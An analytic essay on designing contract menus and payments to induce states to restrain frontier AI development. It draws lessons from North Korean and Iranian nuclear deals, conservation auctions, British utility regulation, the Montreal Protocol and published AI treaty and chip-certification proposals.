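In 1998, American officials began to suspect that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri (Kumchang-ni in American documents). According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, they were suspicious because the military construction crew had also built the Yongbyon nuclear complex, the excavation looked big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. North Korea at first said the site was for storing food and that the United States would have to pay $300 million to see it.

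What North Korea got is harder to establish. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea also asked for a million tons of food. American officials replied that they would not pay for access and that food aid depended only on humanitarian need. In the joint statement of 16 March 1999, North Korea agreed to a first visit in May and further visits later. In return, the United States promised a step to improve relations, which was a project to help North Korean farmers grow potatoes. Press reports mentioned a confidential document that also promised 500,000 tons of food.

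The official announcements for that year add up as follows:

| Date in 1999 | Stated purpose | Food |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | To help fill a shortfall in a United Nations appeal | 100,000 tons |
| April | To accompany the potato project | 100,000 tons |
| 17 May, the day before the inspectors arrived | To answer a new United Nations appeal | 400,000 tons |

Only the 100,000 tons that came with the potato project were officially linked to the inspection. The other two announcements total 500,000 tons, the amount in the press reports, but the United States had also given 500,000 tons in 1998, before any such agreement. So the United States could have given anything from 100,000 to 600,000 tons in exchange for access, depending on how much it would have sent as famine relief anyway.

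NTI values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million, which would match the original demand, but that estimate looks too high. The GAO testified that all American food donations to North Korea since 1996 were worth about $365 million. If that figure includes the food for both 1998 and 1999, the 1999 shipments were worth at most about $200 million, and the part officially tied to the visit at most about $33 million.

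A team of fourteen inspectors spent three days at the Kumchang-ni site in May 1999 and found no reactor. A State Department statement of 25 June, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), described a large complex of tunnels, nearly all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The American report, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), described the site as unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant. Sceptics pointed to satellite pictures of extra vehicles and people before the visit and suspected that North Korea had moved things out. But a second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000, according to the State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000).

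North Korea profited from a suspicion that it had done little to dispel, but it always denied that the site was nuclear. The case is therefore closer to the uncertainty in Benson and Wen's model than to a successful bluff. North Korea's demand for money may not have been pure opportunism. It later said that the site served national security, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that a government might want a high price for showing an enemy a military site, even one that broke no agreement.

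Paying for access may encourage other states to dig suspicious tunnels or, in the case of AI, to put up large windowless buildings with their own power supply. But the visit settled a question that had nearly led Congress to cut off money for the Framework. If the visit cost $33 million, that was a small sum compared with a $4.6 billion deal. North Korea also reportedly wanted $3 billion over three years to stop selling missiles abroad. The United States refused, and the two sides agreed only to hold more talks.

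### Threats and step-by-step offers

Threats came with the fuel and the promised reactors, so it is hard to say how much of North Korea's restraint these payments bought. Perry recalled that in 1994 the United States was within a day of sending major reinforcements to South Korea and was about to evacuate American civilians. Such threats lower a state's reservation value, so a payer that offers money for AI restraint without threats should expect to pay more than the nuclear cases suggest.

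We can also learn little from the nuclear deals about whether a menu would separate capable states from weak ones. The Framework was a single negotiated package. The United States could instead have let North Korea choose between more fuel with an immediate check on its past plutonium and less fuel with a freeze alone. North Korea's choice might have revealed something about what it was hiding, although a government that simply hated inspections would also have chosen the freeze alone.

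American terms for Iran in 2026 came somewhat closer to a menu. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that a memorandum in June, while the two countries were at war, called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver that would not permanently lift sanctions. An American official quoted in IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) said that Iran would get nothing for signing but would earn economic rewards as it handed over nuclear material and dismantled facilities. Washington presented these steps as obligations under one deal, not as alternatives. If Iran had been free to stop after any step, its stopping point would have shown roughly how much it valued the rest of its programme.

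In September, Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* that the president was again willing to ease sanctions and unfreeze Iranian assets. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* describes Tehran's refusal to send it abroad. Iran may value the uranium more than the relief on offer. It may equally expect that, once the uranium is gone, the United States will reimpose sanctions it has only waived, in which case a larger payment on the same terms wouldn't help much.

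## How have contract menus and auctions performed in other public programmes?

Outside the nuclear field, governments have paid much larger groups, such as farmers and factories, for restraint. Some of these programmes are big enough for researchers to estimate what the recipients would have done without the money. Economists call a change *additional* if it would not have happened without the payment. A landowner who would have left the land alone anyway corresponds to a weak state.

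The forest contracts and the climate treaty described first exist only on paper. The other programmes have all run.

### Forest contracts that take some of the money back

If a government pays landowners a fixed amount for every acre of forest, much of the money pays for forest that would have been there anyway. Mason and Plantinga (2011), in *Contracting for Impure Public Goods*, design a menu that reduces this waste. Each contract combines a payment per acre with a lump sum the landowner gives back. A contract that pays more per acre must also have a larger lump sum, or every landowner would choose it.

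Suppose one owner would have 60 acres of trees without any payment and another would have 20. The government offers either $50 an acre less $2,200, or $20 an acre less $400. Before planting anything, the first owner would get $800 from either contract, so he picks the one that pays $50 for each new acre. The second owner would start with a $1,200 loss under that contract, so he picks the other, which pays him nothing overall for his existing trees and $20 for each new acre. A flat $50 an acre would have cost the government $4,000 for existing trees, whereas the menu costs it $800. That $800 is information rent, and it goes to the owner who would have kept the most forest anyway. The second owner also plants less than he would at a flat $50 an acre, as usually happens when a menu reduces rent.

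In a simulation for the whole United States, the best menu added 50 million acres of forest for about $4 billion a year less than a uniform subsidy. Plantinga, in *How well can we predict land use?*, gives results for some states:

| | New forest (acres) | Government's cost: menu | Government's cost: subsidy | Landowners' costs: menu | Landowners' costs: subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 181,000 | $12.0m | $59.5m | $4.2m | $1.6m |
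| Minnesota | 1,262,000 | $84.5m | $163.0m | $31.6m | $19.8m |
| Western Oregon and Washington | 7,000 | $0.4m | $8.0m | $0.2m | under $0.1m |

The government's percentage saving from the menu is largest where there is little new forest to buy. In western Oregon and Washington, the uniform subsidy costs more than $1,000 per additional acre. But landowners' costs are higher under the menu in every row of the table, because under a uniform price the landowners who can grow the new trees most cheaply are the ones who do. Much of the government's saving therefore comes from paying landowners less, and the same forest costs society more overall.

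In this design, the government can measure the forest but doesn't know how much of it each owner would have kept anyway. It can estimate how common each type of owner is from past land use. Even with good data the range is wide. In Plantinga's model, anywhere from 1% to 49% of Alabama's best land would be forest without payment. A payer buying AI restraint would have only a handful of states to study and hardly any history. The way the government handles the lump sum would transfer well, though. Because every landowner still receives money overall, the government can subtract the lump sum from the payment and never has to collect anything.

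Mason and Plantinga assume that a court would enforce the contracts. *Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts when Formal Enforcement is Absent* (Cordero Salas, Roe and Sohngen, 2012) studies forest contracts that no court enforces. The buyer does best to pay nothing until the end of each period, when it can see how much forest is left. The owner who gives up least by keeping forest still collects an information rent. If the two sides don't expect enough from future deals, the buyer has to settle for less forest or none.

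They mention that the landowner could be a government, whose conservation record might partly reveal its type. But their contracts also rely on forests growing back slowly, so the buyer has nothing to renegotiate once the owner has cut the trees down. A state that restarted an idle data centre could offer to switch it off again the next day, and the payer would be tempted to make a new deal.

### A climate treaty with two options

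A treaty between governments is closer to the payer's problem, because no country has to join. In *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012), each country privately knows what cutting its emissions would cost and how hard it would be politically. Others can observe how much effort it makes, for instance by satellite.

Let α be the share of the benefit from a country's effort that stays at home, and let θ be the country's efficiency at cutting emissions. An effort of *e* costs the country *e*²/(2θ). Left alone, it chooses an effort of αθ rather than the efficient level, θ, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else.

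A permit market could achieve this. The treaty would give every country the same duty, equal to the average efficient effort, and let countries trade duties at a price of 1 − α, the value of a unit of effort to the rest of the world. The trouble is that an inefficient country would have to pay others to take over much of its duty. It ends up with θ/2, compared with α²θ/2 + α(1 − α)*m* if there is no treaty, where *m* is the average efficiency. The least efficient country, with efficiency θ₀, therefore refuses to join if

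α > θ₀ / (2*m* − θ₀).

If efficiency is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 2, the threshold is 0.5. At α = 0.85, the least efficient country gets 0.50 from the market and 0.55 without a treaty, and the least efficient 38% of countries would prefer no treaty. The treaty can't simply give these countries lighter duties, because every country would claim to need them.

Martimort and Sand-Zantman replace the market with two options. Under the flat option, a country pays into a fund and changes nothing. Under the incentive option, it pays in more but then earns a subsidy for each unit of effort. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, set the subsidy at the full value of effort to other countries, which is 0.15 in this example. The 2012 paper shows that a lower subsidy does better, and here the best one is about 0.10:

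| | Subsidy of 0.15 | Subsidy of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries choosing the incentive option | 30% | 40% |
| Payment under the flat option | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Payment under the incentive option | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 37% | 43% |

With a lower subsidy, each country in the incentive option cuts emissions by slightly less than the efficient amount. The lower subsidy also costs the fund less, so the entry payment falls and more countries choose that option. Every country joins, but the treaty achieves less than half of the possible gain, mainly because 60% of its members don't cut emissions any further.

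The flat payment equals what a country gains from the others' extra effort, so the country is willing to pay only if its refusal would end that effort. Martimort and Sand-Zantman assume that a single refusal makes the whole treaty collapse. They show that if the others would carry on regardless, no treaty can improve on having none. A hundred governments seem unlikely to abandon a climate treaty because one small country stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol used a weaker version of the threat, taking effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the relevant emissions had ratified it.

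The threat might be more believable in a race between two or three leading AI states, but the menu would attract the wrong states. It buys effort from whoever can supply it cheaply. That makes sense for the climate because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from. With AI, weak states can supply restraint most cheaply. The capable states would take the flat option and continue their own programmes while paying weak states to stop.

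### Paying American farmers not to farm

The US Conservation Reserve Program has paid landowners since 1985 to take fragile cropland out of production, typically for ten years. They receive about $72 an acre each year, according to Resources for the Future's *Landmark Conservation Program Benefits Rural Economies* (2026). Most of the land has entered through auctions. Landowners bid the rent they want and say what they would plant, and the Department of Agriculture ranks the bids by price and environmental benefit. The department doesn't know the lowest rent each landowner would accept, but it caps bids using local rents and soil quality.

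Kirwan, Lubowski and Roberts (2005), in *How Cost-Effective Are Land Retirement Auctions?*, estimate that between 10% and 40% of the payments to landowners are rents, meaning money beyond the minimum they would have accepted.

A larger problem is that the payments change little. Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, compare landowners who narrowly won a contract with those who narrowly lost. The two groups farmed about the same share of their land before the auction, so the narrow losers show what the narrow winners would have done without a contract. Winning reduced farming by only about a quarter of the area under contract, which means three in four of these winners would have left the land unfarmed anyway. Aspelund and Russo (2025) report the same share in a later version.

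Cheating doesn't explain this. Aspelund and Russo examined aerial photographs of more than 1,000 fields under contract and found no sign that owners were breaking the rules. The programme could verify that nobody was farming the land, but not whether anybody would have farmed it without the payment. Inspections of AI training would likewise not show whether a state would have trained a frontier model if it hadn't been paid.

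The auction also favours the wrong bidders to some extent. In 2016 the department rejected 82% of bids, which showed what most bidders did without a contract. Those who asked for more money were more likely to keep farming. The lowest bids therefore tended to come from people whose land use a contract would change least.

This adverse selection was serious for some contracts and mild for others. People who offered to plant or maintain trees were especially unlikely to have farmed the land otherwise, and Aspelund and Russo estimate that a competitive market in tree contracts would collapse, like Akerlof's market for used cars. For the basic contract, a competitive market would lose only about 4% of the possible gain to adverse selection. One reason may be that new land qualifies only if the owner grew crops on it for at least four years during a period that ended well before the auction, so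 nobody can qualify by starting to farm just before it.

Aspelund and Russo estimate that each auction produces a net gain of $126 million, about 15% of what an ideal choice of contracts would achieve. In their simulations, an auction that awards fewer contracts and gives higher scores to land its owner would probably have farmed, judging by soil quality and the choice of planting, gains another $284 million. Switching to a theoretically superior auction format without predicting who would have farmed does slightly worse than the existing auction, so here too better information adds more value than a better auction format.

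A deal between states would lack the programme's legal enforcement and its competition. A landowner who leaves early has to refund every payment plus a 25% penalty, and an average auction attracts about 36,800 bidders. Hellerstein, Higgins and Roberts (2015), in *Options for Improving Conservation Programs*, warn that auctions lose much of their advantage when there are few sellers.

Laboratory experiments also tested two alternatives to the cap on bids. In one, the buyer compares each bid with an estimate of the land's value, which cut costs by up to 18%. In the other, the buyer groups similar sellers and always rejects the most expensive bids in each group, which cut costs by up to 14%. A payer could similarly compare a state's price with its stock of chips. Rejecting the most expensive bids makes less sense when they may come from the two or three states whose restraint matters most.

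### Field trials of redesigned contracts

In a trial in Mexico, Santiago Izquierdo-Tort, Seema Jayachandran and Santiago Saavedra (2024) compared two contracts for protecting forest. The usual contract let landowners choose which parcels to enrol, so they could leave out any they planned to clear. The other required them to enrol all of their forest. Requiring full enrolment reduced deforestation by 41% compared with the usual contract and was about four times as cost-effective.

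The equivalent for AI would be to pay for restraint across a state's whole programme instead of at sites the state picks, since a government would offer the data centres it already planned to close. But a state could leave a secret data centre out of either kind of contract, whereas the Mexican landowners couldn't hide a forest from a satellite.

A trial in Punjab, India, tested whether paying part of the money in advance increases compliance. Kelsey Jack and colleagues offered farmers money to refrain from burning crop stubble, which causes severe air pollution. Some would receive everything after an inspection, while others got part of the money in advance and kept it whatever they did. Farmers who got the advance were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to comply, even though they had less left to earn by complying. The contract without an advance mostly paid farmers who wouldn't have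 burned their stubble anyway.

This seems to contradict Cordero Salas and colleagues' advice to withhold all payment until the end. Their model assumes that the owner doesn't need cash early, while the Punjab farmers may have been short of money or doubted that they would ever be paid. A rich state wouldn't need the cash early, but it might well doubt that it would be paid. A modest advance could therefore be worth its cost, although weak states would readily accept it too.

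Both trials changed a single contract and did not offer a menu. A trial in Malawi, which Jack published in 2013, tested whether bidding reveals useful information. Some landholders won tree-planting contracts in an auction, and others got the same contracts by lottery. The auction winners, who were willing to accept the least money, kept significantly more trees alive over three years, which cut the cost of each surviving tree by about 30%. In an auction for AI restraint, the lowest bids would come from the states least likely to build frontier AI anyway, so paying them would achieve the least.

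### A menu for British electricity companies

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has used a menu of contracts. It decides in advance how much the companies that run local electricity networks may charge customers to cover their investment. Each company knows more than Ofgem about what it needs to spend. If Ofgem accepted the companies' forecasts and let them keep part of any saving, they would forecast high and spend less.

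For the five years from 2005, Ofgem therefore tied each company's terms to its forecast. Ofgem's consultants estimated what each company should need, which the table sets at 100. A company that forecast close to this figure kept more of any saving and received a bonus. One that forecast much more got a larger allowance but kept less of any saving and paid a penalty.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of any saving or overspend | Bonus or penalty | Result if it spends 100 | Result if it spends 120 | Result if it spends 140 |
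|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 | **+4.5** | −3.5 | −11.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 | +3.6 | **−2.4** | −8.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | +0.6 | −3.4 | **−7.4** |

Accurate forecasting gives the best result, shown in bold, in each of the last three columns. A company that needed to spend only 100 earned a rent of 4.5 for reporting that. This menu is close to the short menus that Rogerson studied.

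Ofgem kept the menu in later reviews as the Information Quality Incentive, then dropped it for the price controls that began in 2021. It is hard to say how honest the menu made companies' forecasts. Many companies spent less than their allowances in the 2010s, but they could have done so by padding their forecasts or by finding real savings, which the menu also rewarded.

The menu rewards accurate forecasts only if a company can't influence the estimate Ofgem compares them with. Suppose a company that needs 100 persuades Ofgem that it needs 120, and also forecasts 120. Its allowance is then 126, and it gains more than 13 instead of 4.5. Ofgem later based its estimates partly on the companies' own forecasts, which gave them some reason to forecast high together. States could likewise exaggerate their capabilities together if the payer judged each state's capability by comparison with what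 the others claimed.

Ofgem had two advantages that the payer would lack. It could see what each company eventually spent, which let it share savings and overspending. The companies also couldn't walk away, since they needed a licence to operate. Even the menu's worst terms therefore only had to be better than the other options for the companies that chose them, whereas a state can always refuse the whole menu.

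### Closing factories under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the clearest case of governments successfully paying others to give up a technology. Richer countries pay into its Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of giving up chemicals that destroy ozone. In the late 1990s, the Fund agreed to give China $62 million to phase out halons, used in fire extinguishers, and up to $150 million to stop producing CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and foams.

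The Fund negotiated a total with China for each industry rather than screening it with a menu, and the Chinese environmental agency then used tenders to choose which factories to pay. Each factory knew better than the agency how much it would lose by closing, but had to compete with others for the money. Inspectors could check that a factory had dismantled its equipment. Because the Fund had already agreed on the total, low bids mainly left China with more money for the rest of its phase-out. Any rent from overstating the national cost also stayed in China.

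The tenders worked within China, where there were many bidders and a government that could enforce the result. The Fund itself faced only one seller, China, and the two settled the price by bargaining. A payer could copy this arrangement by agreeing on a sum with another government and letting it choose which AI companies or data centres to close. That might make restraint cheaper for the state, but the payer still wouldn't learn how much the state's whole programme was worth.

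The Fund could estimate what its money would stop more easily than the payer could. A factory that was making CFCs every year would probably have continued, so its past production was good evidence of what it would have made without the payment. A frontier AI programme may matter mostly for what it could do next year, and its past activity would be weaker evidence of that.

Even here, closing the known factories did not prevent a later rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam. Atmospheric measurements published in 2018 showed that the rise had begun in about 2012. A study the following year traced at least 40% to 60% of it to eastern China, where new production had probably started illegally. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. Stations hundreds of kilometres away had detected the gas in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable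 trace.

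## What would current AI proposals offer to capable and to weak states?

Published proposals for limiting frontier AI already contain most of what a contract needs, including benefits, obligations and inspections. Four of them cover most of the range. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of AI with states that hold back or join safety agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would stop large training runs everywhere. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let states import the best AI chips only if an international agency certified that they regulate AI properly. Goldstein and Salib want the US to be ready to threaten throttling to get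 China to accept a mutual slowdown.

| Proposal | What a state gets | What it gives up | What inspectors check | Do terms depend on proven capability? | What a bluff gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing | Computing resources, access to AI systems or money | Risky development, or freedom from safety rules | Safe development practices, with details left open | No | Nothing, unless states negotiate their shares |
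| Training treaty | Others' restraint, security, AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Large training runs and some research | Chips, data centres and researchers | No, except perhaps for council seats | Possibly a seat |
| Chips for certified states | Imports of the best chips | Unregulated frontier training | Domestic regulation, chip records, data centres | No | Nothing |
| Threat of throttling | Relief from the threat | Frontier development at full speed | Not specified | No, it concerns only China | Probably a threat of its own |

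### Benefits for states that hold back

Benefit sharing is the closest of these to paying for restraint. Dennis and colleagues envisage a leading state paying others, mainly those behind the frontier, not to pursue risky strategies of their own. They don't say how to set the amount. If every recipient gets the same amount, a weak state doesn't need to exaggerate its capabilities, because it collects the full payment for giving up almost nothing. If each state negotiates its own share, each has a reason to announce an ambitious AI programme before negotiating.

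Access to AI systems may be worth less than it seems, because people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in January 2025. The companies that make them all excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so access would be worth more there. Elsewhere, the payer would have to offer something companies don't sell, such as models too dangerous for general release.

A capable state might want more than benefits, because if it stops while the payer continues, the payer could become so much more powerful that it no longer needs to keep its promises. To compensate, the payer might have to share power, for example by giving the state a say in how the payer uses its most advanced models, or by guaranteeing the state's security. A weak state would give up much less and might settle for money.

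A contract for restraint bars the recipient country from developing competing models. Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions like this could make a country dependent on foreign AI and leave it worse off than before if the benefits stopped.

### A treaty with the same limits for everyone

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts research that would make training more efficient. States that stay out lose access to AI chips and may face sanctions or, eventually, action to disrupt their programmes.

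A member's main benefit is that everyone else stops too. A state that fears superintelligence gains from this however capable it is, so nobody has to work out what its programme was worth. A state that thinks the danger is small and its own prospects are good may give up more than it gets, so the treaty relies on pressure to bring it in.

Under this treaty, a weak state has little reason to exaggerate its power unless it wants a seat on the Executive Council. The council begins with the US and China and could add states with significant power or leverage over AI development.

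Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A payer that already had an agreement with both would therefore be buying restraint from states about a couple of years behind. If research continued, more states would join this group over time, because the computing power needed for a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who now need to watch clusters as small as 16 H100s would have to watch clusters as small as about 5 after one year and 2 after two years.

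### Chips as payment

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set standards and check that each state enforces them. Only states that passed could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. A registry of who owns these chips could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC.

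A certified state may import chips and train frontier models as long as it regulates them, so certification isn't a contract for restraint. A weak state could probably pass easily because it has few AI companies to regulate, and it might then use the imported chips to become capable. Withholding chips is still a useful penalty for breaking an agreement. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so a state can't stockpile enough to be safe from losing access.

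Belfield's proposal also suggests a way to make bluffing less profitable. In the running example the payer pays in money, which is worth the same to every state, but large numbers of chips are worth more to a state with the data centres, electricity and engineers to use them. Suppose the payer offers a capable state nothing but chips, worth 10 to that state and 3 to a weak one. A weak state that bluffs then gains 1 instead of 8, so the payer can offer it 3 in money to stay honest. If the chips cost the payer 10, the payer gains 3.0 on average without inspecting any state, compared with 0.7 from the best single price.

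A weak state could rent the chips to foreign companies, and a capable state could use them to train the models it had promised not to train. Belfield describes chip features that might help. Checks on a chip's location would make it harder to move abroad. Limits on how fast chips exchange data would make it hard to combine them for frontier training, though the chips could still run existing models. But Belfield notes that progress in training across scattered chips would weaken any policy that relies on controlling large clusters.

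Belfield expects some states to object that the agreement unfairly divides countries by whether they are allowed to have the technology. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might resent having to meet the standards first. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way out of the existing export controls.

Goldstein and Salib's threat concerns a single state that clearly has a serious programme, so bluffing is hardly an issue. If the US threatened every state that looked capable, weak states would have less reason to exaggerate their capabilities, but capable states would have more reason to hide theirs.

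### Models of AI agreements

No published proposal or model appears to contain a menu designed to make states reveal their AI capabilities. Several papers from 2026 use game theory to study restraint, but they ask different questions:

- *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies how fast two firms develop AI. In one pattern it examines, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.
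- *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) asks when two states would each choose to pause, depending on the gap between them and the size of the winner's advantage.
- *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) does include private information, but about whether a leading state is restrained or aggressive.
- *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* applies the theory of screening to AI agents instead of governments.

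Of the current proposals, the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) comes closest to a contract. Two countries can agree to pause, pay for monitoring, and restart if one catches the other advancing in secret. The pause lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months to catch up. The leader then has less time to react to cheating and needs more monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, still well short of the five years in Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting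 group AI Futures Project.

In Gan's analysis, which treats each country's capability as known, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If computing power were secret, such a follower would want to pass for a weaker one to get lighter monitoring. A menu for a pause agreement would therefore have to account for countries hiding their computing power, even if it involved no payments.

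### Could proof of capability make a race more dangerous?

If a menu separates capable states from weak ones, rivals learn how strong their competitors are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how that knowledge affects safety. In their model, two states race to build a powerful technology, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. Better performance makes a state more likely to win. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

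They compare three conditions:

- *No information*: a state doesn't know even its own capability.
- *Private information*: a state knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- *Public information*: a state knows both.

Suppose first that the better performer always wins. With public information, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because a close rival could overtake it by taking more risk. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is Δ/η, up to 1. Here η is *enmity*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk, one ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90% chance.

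With private information, a state can't respond to its rival's actual capability, so it chooses its level of safety based on its own capability. A strong state expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes more risk. The most dangerous race is therefore between two weak states, whereas with public information it is between two evenly matched ones. If capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1.8 and enmity is 0.9, the average chance of disaster is about 37% with private information and 42% with public information.

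The comparison changes when luck plays a larger part. A state close behind then gains less by cutting safety, and with public information both sides quickly become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure the role of luck by *decisiveness*, which is higher when a small lead in performance matters more. In their main example, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95% chance. Having no information is always at least as safe as private information, but a government can hardly choose not to know its own capability.

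Four historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US believed it was far behind and quickly built up its force. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. A check that exposed the bluff might have prevented some of this buildup. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was proof of capability from a close rival. The US then hurried its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

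South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off an arms race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states that knew they were far behind didn't try to compete. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations.

For AI, the model suggests that revealing a state's weakness would usually ease tensions, while proof that a state is close to the frontier could be dangerous. The danger depends on how decisive the race is. If AI systems increasingly do AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, which suggests the race would be highly decisive.

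But the model describes a race with no agreement, and a capable state that signs a contract for restraint leaves the race. So the main danger is probably that a state shows it is nearly level with the payer, the two then fail to agree on terms, and both now know how close they are.

### Leaving the evidence with a third party

A third party could examine the evidence and tell the payer only which contract a state qualified for. The International AI Agency that Belfield proposes would suit this role, since it would already be auditing chips and data centres. Some of its checks could reveal very little. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends randomly chosen chips a problem to solve and times the answers. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with something undeclared, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is.

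Even from a bare pass, the payer learns that the state is above the threshold. How much that matters depends on what the payer believed before. Nobody would learn much if China passed, but a pass by a country that few people took seriously could cause alarm. The agency could limit the damage by withholding its verdict until both sides had signed a contract with terms for either result. A failed negotiation would then reveal nothing new. After signing, the size of the payment would still reveal the result unless the money came from a shared fund like the one suggested for renewals.

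Building such an agency would take time. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before its members agreed on a standard text for inspections. Belfield also says that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets. The payer would also have to spend large sums based on inspectors' findings without seeing their evidence, which may be harder to accept than the inspections themselves.

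### An illustrative menu

Existing proposals contain enough terms to build a menu with three options: no deal, a light deal and a demanding one. The version below illustrates this menu in the units of the running example and is not a recommendation or an estimate for any real state. A state that refuses both deals continues its programme.

| | Light option | Demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | The same |
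| Proof before payment | A declaration of its chips | A year of chip records and a rerun of part of an earlier training run |
| Checks afterwards | Remote checks and random audits | Inspectors in every large data centre |
| Benefits | Money and AI access worth 3.2 | Money worth 6, and chips worth 6 to a capable state and 1 to a weak one |

The limit on training comes from Scher and colleagues, the chips and audits from Belfield, and the money and access from Dennis and colleagues. Suppose the limit stops a state's whole programme, so that a capable state gives up 10 and a weak one 2. The proof for the demanding option exposes 80% of bluffs. It costs the payer 0.8 and a capable state 1.6 in lost secrets. The checks under the light option find a quarter of hidden programmes, which the payer can then shut down.

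Compared with refusing, each state gains or loses the following on average:

| | Light option | Demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state | +1.2 | +1.0 (by bluffing) |
| Capable state that stops | −6.8 | +0.4 |
| Capable state that hides its programme | −0.1 | Not applicable |

So a weak state takes the light option and a capable one takes the demanding option. If the chips cost the payer as much as they are worth to a capable state, the payer gains about 2.0 on average before paying for the search for hidden programmes. After paying for the search, it still gains more than the 0.7 it would get from the best single price, as long as the search costs less than about 1.9 for each state that takes the light option.

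A weak state that claims to be capable has a 20% chance of passing. If it passes, it gets benefits worth 7 to it and gives up 2, so bluffing yields 1.0 on average. Paying partly in chips makes bluffing less rewarding. If the demanding option paid 12 in money, or if a weak state could rent out its chips for their full value, bluffing would yield 2.0 on average, and the light option would have to pay at least 4 to deter it.

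A capable state that takes the light option but secretly continues its programme has a programme worth 10 and benefits worth 3.2. It has a 75% chance of keeping both, so hiding is worth 9.9, slightly less than refusing. This result depends heavily on the payer's ability to shut down any programme it finds. If a state caught hiding lost only its benefits, hiding would be worth 12.4 and the menu would fail. If the payer could halve the programme's value by cutting off chips, the checks would have to find about 34% of hidden programmes instead of 25%.

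A threat like Goldstein and Salib's would save the payer only a little. Suppose controls halve the value of any programme whose owner refuses a deal, so a capable state gets only 5 by refusing. The payer could cut the demanding payment by about 5 if refusal were the state's only alternative, but the state can also avoid the controls by taking the light option and hiding its programme. To deter this, the demanding option must still pay about 10.6, compared with 11.6 without any threat. The threat would save more only if the payer got better at finding hidden programmes.

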